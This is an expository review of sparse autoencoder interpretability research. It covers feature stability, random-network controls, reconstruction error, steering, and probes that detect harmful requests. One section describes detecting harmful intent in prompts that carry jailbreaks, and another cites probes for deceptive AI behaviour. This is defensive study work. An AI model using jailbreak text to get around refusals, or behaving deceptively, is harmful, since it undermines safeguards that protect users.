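In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using agreement between training runs as a test. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. To see which features mattered, they removed some of those found in at least 95 percent of runs, and separately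 removed four times as many of those found in at most 5 percent. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

The stable features were also more interesting. The word "phrase" appeared in 32 percent of their descriptions but only 4 percent of the descriptions of unstable features, which more often mentioned fragments of words. This supports Riggs's use of MCS as a rough guide to which features matter. The unstable features together still occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that part into different directions.

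Even if these SAEs agreed perfectly, that would not show that the model uses the features they find. They all learn from the same model's activations on the same kind of text, and a pattern in the text can appear in those activations whether or not the model uses it.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing is one way to separate features that reflect the text from those that reflect what a model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had already done this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE still found many single-token features, for words such as "span" and "file". The team could not interpret other features, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code.

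Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with untrained ones and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As another control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and scored 100 features from each. To score a feature, they gave a language model the feature's description and asked it to judge whether the tokens marked as activating the feature were marked correctly.

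In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and noise does not. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = D**z**, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives another sparse sum with the same strengths:

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

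An SAE trained on a random network can find readable features that were already present in the network's input. Heap and colleagues showed in toy experiments that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

When critics took these results to discredit SAEs, Riggs replied on LessWrong that single-token features explained the similar scores. These features are the easiest to describe, and all three random-network examples that Riggs saw in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Heap and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation. In trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The gap in scores was also larger for Pythia-70M, the model Riggs had used, than for the biggest models. The paper was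 originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments show.

Riggs also argued that, in a random network, no SAE would find the feature for the beginning and end of the first sentence. This claim is plausible but untested.

These results most weaken the case for labels based only on what activates a feature, especially when it responds to a single word. Evidence from removing a feature is harder to dismiss because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE is trained without information about what later layers do with the activations. If removing a feature has a sensible effect on the predictions, that effect must come from the model. The sharp fall in the probability of " Of" when Riggs removed the title-case feature is therefore better evidence that the model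 uses the feature than the label "title case" is.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model but made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder at its random starting values instead. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at or above 0.8.

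The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every test. A language model given descriptions of their features could judge whether a text would activate a feature, and was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a fully trained SAE and 50 percent for guessing. Their reconstructions explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained SAE. They did as well as the trained SAEs or slightly better on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

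However, "soft-frozen" directions can be far from random. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful one can turn toward it until their similarity reaches 0.6 without breaking the rule, which is not far below the 0.7 at which Paulo and Belrose count two features as the same. The fully frozen versions, which are a stricter test, did worse. They explained only 58 to 60 percent of the variance, and with a random encoder about 30 percent of features had a description with an accuracy above 0.7.

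Random directions did surprisingly well at detecting a concept, such as a text's topic or a person's profession, from a single feature. At one setting, the trained SAE and the SAE with random directions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The test also leaves little room for differences, since raw residual-stream dimensions at the same layer of the same model score 0.65 in *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark the test comes from.

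The group also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, but another design found just 3 of the 3,200. Conjecture's encouraging toy result had used only twice as many directions as dimensions, a much easier problem. The volunteers used a ReLU design that was not among the four, and their dictionaries were much smaller relative to the width of the residual stream.

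Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They show that a feature can have a readable description, and even allow a successful edit, when training has only partly shaped its direction. In the fact-editing test, SAEs with fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. Learning the directions clearly helped, but searching through enough random ones achieved much of the same result. This affects the volunteers' name-completion test too, because they chose the most helpful features from a large dictionary and compared them with principal components and a non-sparse dictionary, but not with random directions.

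## Tests of faithful reconstruction and practical use

In July 2023 Riggs wanted a dictionary to represent the activations faithfully and to offer a simple way to specify traits such as honesty. Researchers can test both without agreeing on what any single feature means.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The group gave a first figure for faithfulness in September 2023, when it announced its paper in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. In a bonus section, it answered "No" to the question of whether it had found all the features. The group replaced the activations in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small with an SAE's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured how well the model still predicted web text. With about 60 features active per token, perplexity was 2.6 higher than without the SAE.

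The group had trained this SAE partly on the outcome it was measuring, which gave it an advantage. Its training loss included the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, which measures how far the two differ. The size of the effect also depends on the model's original perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a 2.6-point rise from 10 to 12.6 adds 0.23 to the loss, while a rise from 25 to 27.6 adds only 0.10.

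The group thought the gap was quite small for four months' work by three main researchers. They thought people with more skill in mathematics or machine learning might be able to close it, or that the model might not represent everything as directions. They also worried that each additional thousand features might only halve the remaining error, so that no finite dictionary would be complete.

Part of the error came from the L1 penalty, which makes an SAE rebuild a 2 as 1.5. More generally, if a feature's true strength is *a* and the SAE assigns it the strength *c*, the loss is

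$$(a - c)^2 + \alpha c, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } c = a - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The SAE subtracts the same amount from every feature's strength. With α equal to 1, a strength of 2 falls to 1.5 and a strength of 0.5 falls to 0, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs apply the same penalty to each active feature regardless of its strength. Even so, the reconstructions in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, are about 10 percent shorter than the original vectors.

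That last figure comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) (Smith is Riggs). They studied the error vector, **x** − **x̂**, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error. A similar linear prediction of the error's size explained 70 to 95 percent. Shrinkage could not account for this, because it would make the predicted error point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

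The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features smaller dictionaries had not learned. The rest, which Engels and the others called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers for a given number of active features. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were harder to describe. A slower and more thorough way of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

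This favours the second of the group's two explanations from 2023, but not decisively. The claim that larger dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear error is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the error fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

Curved structures may be among the things SAEs struggle to capture. Engels had already found language models that represent the days of the week as a circle. In May 2026, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reported that different SAE features cover different stretches of such a curve. Along a curve for temperature, for example, a feature labelled as cold weather is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Goodfire recovered whole shapes by grouping features whose activity was statistically related. A feature's label can therefore be accurate without describing the larger structure the feature belongs to.

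### Detecting harmful intent

The best-documented test of a trait comparable to honesty concerned harmful intent. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that relies on one or a few features has less room to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

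The study compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the residual stream by a learned weight and adds up the results. The training set contained about 4,000 prompts, and the activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

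The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Detectors with about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had therefore failed to reconstruct some information about harmful intent, though the loss was visible only on unfamiliar prompts.

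Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. Of these tests, this one came closest to testing for honesty. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on many datasets and under difficult conditions such as scarce or wrongly labelled data, and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so this evidence is not fully independent. The group added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, progress on the first of Riggs's two properties would not necessarily bring progress on the second.

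DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority because of this and other work. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not think them useless.

Sam Marks, who had released open-source dictionaries in 2023, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. He therefore saw the result as evidence about interpretability in general rather than about SAEs in particular. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that a large gap was a bad sign whether the SAE had missed the concept or the model had no such concept. Nanda had also changed his mind because of other failed applications and known defects of SAEs. Marks's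 objection is persuasive for the detectors built on a few features, but it does not explain why an ordinary linear probe did worse on the reconstructions.

Marks thought SAEs were more promising where nobody has examples that isolate the unwanted behaviour. In earlier work, Marks and others had studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They examined its features and removed those related to gender, without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still thought the argument was sound for harder cases.

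### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers could also use a dictionary to specify a trait by making the model show it. In this method, called steering, they add a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, or hold the feature at a high strength. Anthropic popularized steering in 2024 with a version of its model Claude that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on 500 concepts, which they took from existing labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model graded each steered text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

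$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single grade of zero makes the score zero. A text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't answer the question scores zero. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
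|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting had an advantage because these models were built to follow instructions. The difference in means is a fairer comparison, and it beat SAEs on both tasks. It is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it, and it needs only a small labelled dataset.

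Poor labels caused most of the gap in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They acknowledged that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader concepts, a weakness also seen with Riggs's features.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, suggests why. A feature that responds to a concept in the input need not make the model write about it. They gave each feature an input score, for how well its activations match the tokens it promotes under the logit lens, and an output score, for how strongly it pushes the model to produce those tokens. Features with a high output score steered much better, while those with a high input score were fairly ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Riggs had examined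 both what activates a feature and how it affects the output in 2023, but most automatic labels describe only what activates it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to *AxBench* in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several of the forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a standard method of light retraining that had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better. Ignoring the output score when selecting pairs made only a modest difference, which suggests that good labels mattered more here.

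This shows that the original benchmark understated what SAE features can do. However, Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the concepts that their features matched best, whereas someone who wants to steer a model towards honesty may not find a suitable feature. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs. They described steering as "controlled damage" to the model and did not recommend it for products. They valued it more as an experiment. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

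*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. A concept is often split across several features, and those that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe steer about equally well. Adding these features to the selection may therefore help, but the procedure then relies on a probe to find the right part of the dictionary.

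### Finding what nobody was looking for

Detection and steering start from a concept someone has already chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results apply only to such tasks, and that SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. An auditor might use them to look for an unsuspected bias in a model, and a medical researcher might use them to look for an unknown predictor of disease.

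In the DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. One of the best appeared to be a feature for question marks. They checked the data and found questions only in the harmless set, because every harmful prompt was an instruction. A detector could therefore have scored well by using punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs had helped improve the data for the linear probe that beat them. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

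*What's In My Human Feedback?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, applies the same idea to the data that companies use to train chatbots. These datasets record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. The method uses SAEs to describe both the preferences a dataset can measure and the ones its annotators express. It found a few readable features in each of seven datasets, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

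Riggs came closest to testing the hope of 2023 in related work with Jannik Brinkmann in 2024. They studied a preference model, which is trained on comparisons between responses and then supplies the reward when a company trains a chatbot. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* set out to check whether this model, which had 7 billion parameters, rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and not deception or flattery. Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on the model and looked for the features that raised or lowered the reward most.

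They found features that affected the reward, and could change it by editing answers accordingly. But a reader pointed out that many of these features looked superficial. The model penalised web addresses, for example. Riggs mostly blamed the preference model, which was trained on inconsistent data and was poor at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Riggs also thought the SAEs had found the relevant features but divided them inefficiently, since several features for web addresses pointed in similar directions. Features for film titles and famous names did not work as expected, and Riggs acknowledged that the search had missed some features that mattered to the reward. The study uncovered odd preferences that nobody had specified, but no feature for honesty.

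### Where the early researchers went next

Sharkey, who had supervised the volunteers' paper, reviewed the original Conjecture report after both 2023 papers came out. Sharkey still expected SAEs to be central to the field, but listed several unsolved problems besides shrinkage. SAEs find directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network uses, and they probably divide the activations too finely. They don't automatically summarize how features interact, and they don't adequately handle attention heads that do several jobs. Sharkey's group later switched from decomposing a model's activations to decomposing its weights.

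Lewis Smith, who worked on the DeepMind study, has since written that people still find SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging, as an approximation rather than a list of the model's true variables. Smith left open whether this justifies their cost.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso calls the disappointment "an overcorrection". He concedes that SAEs explain only about 80 percent of the variance and were no help in his own research. But many of their features are readable, and researchers can still trace how features affect one another by treating the reconstruction error as an extra component. If that component matters a great deal, the SAE has missed something relevant. He would try many new ways of training SAEs, such as letting earlier tokens influence which features are active. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues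 measured suggests that such changes are more likely to help than larger dictionaries.

Riggs still pursues the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering a network completely ("ambitious mech interp"), but no longer through SAEs. In March 2026 Riggs wrote that SAEs had had several problems over the years, including features that split into narrower ones, features that span several layers and features with no causal role. Researchers had found many remedies, but Riggs did not think any derivative of SAEs would achieve that goal. Riggs saw more promise in the weight decomposition developed by Sharkey's colleagues. Its components add up to the original model, so unlike SAEs, it leaves no unexplained remainder.

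Riggs's own work is now on tensor transformers, which are designed to be easier to analyse. An ordinary MLP multiplies its input by a matrix *L*, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix *D*. The tensor version uses two input matrices, *L* and *R*, and multiplies their results entry by entry:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(L\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{Bilinear}(\mathbf{x}) = D\,(L\mathbf{x} \odot R\mathbf{x})$$

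In the ordinary version, the input determines which neurons are switched off, so you can't tell from the weights alone how one feature affects another. Riggs ran into this problem in 2023 while trying to connect features in the residual stream to features in the MLP. In the tensor version, every output is a sum of products of two inputs, with coefficients that depend only on the weights. Attention needs a similar change, in which the product of two attention patterns replaces the usual softmax. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs reported that a model of about 500 million parameters needed roughly 4 percent more training data than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. After allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimated that the tensor model was somewhere between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better. Smaller versions did much worse, possibly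 because Riggs had started from code tuned for ordinary attention at that size.

The easier mathematics has not yet made a whole language model understandable. Later in 2026, Riggs urged other researchers to use tensor transformers for small models but admitted that reverse-engineering even one language task was "still really hard". Riggs could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.
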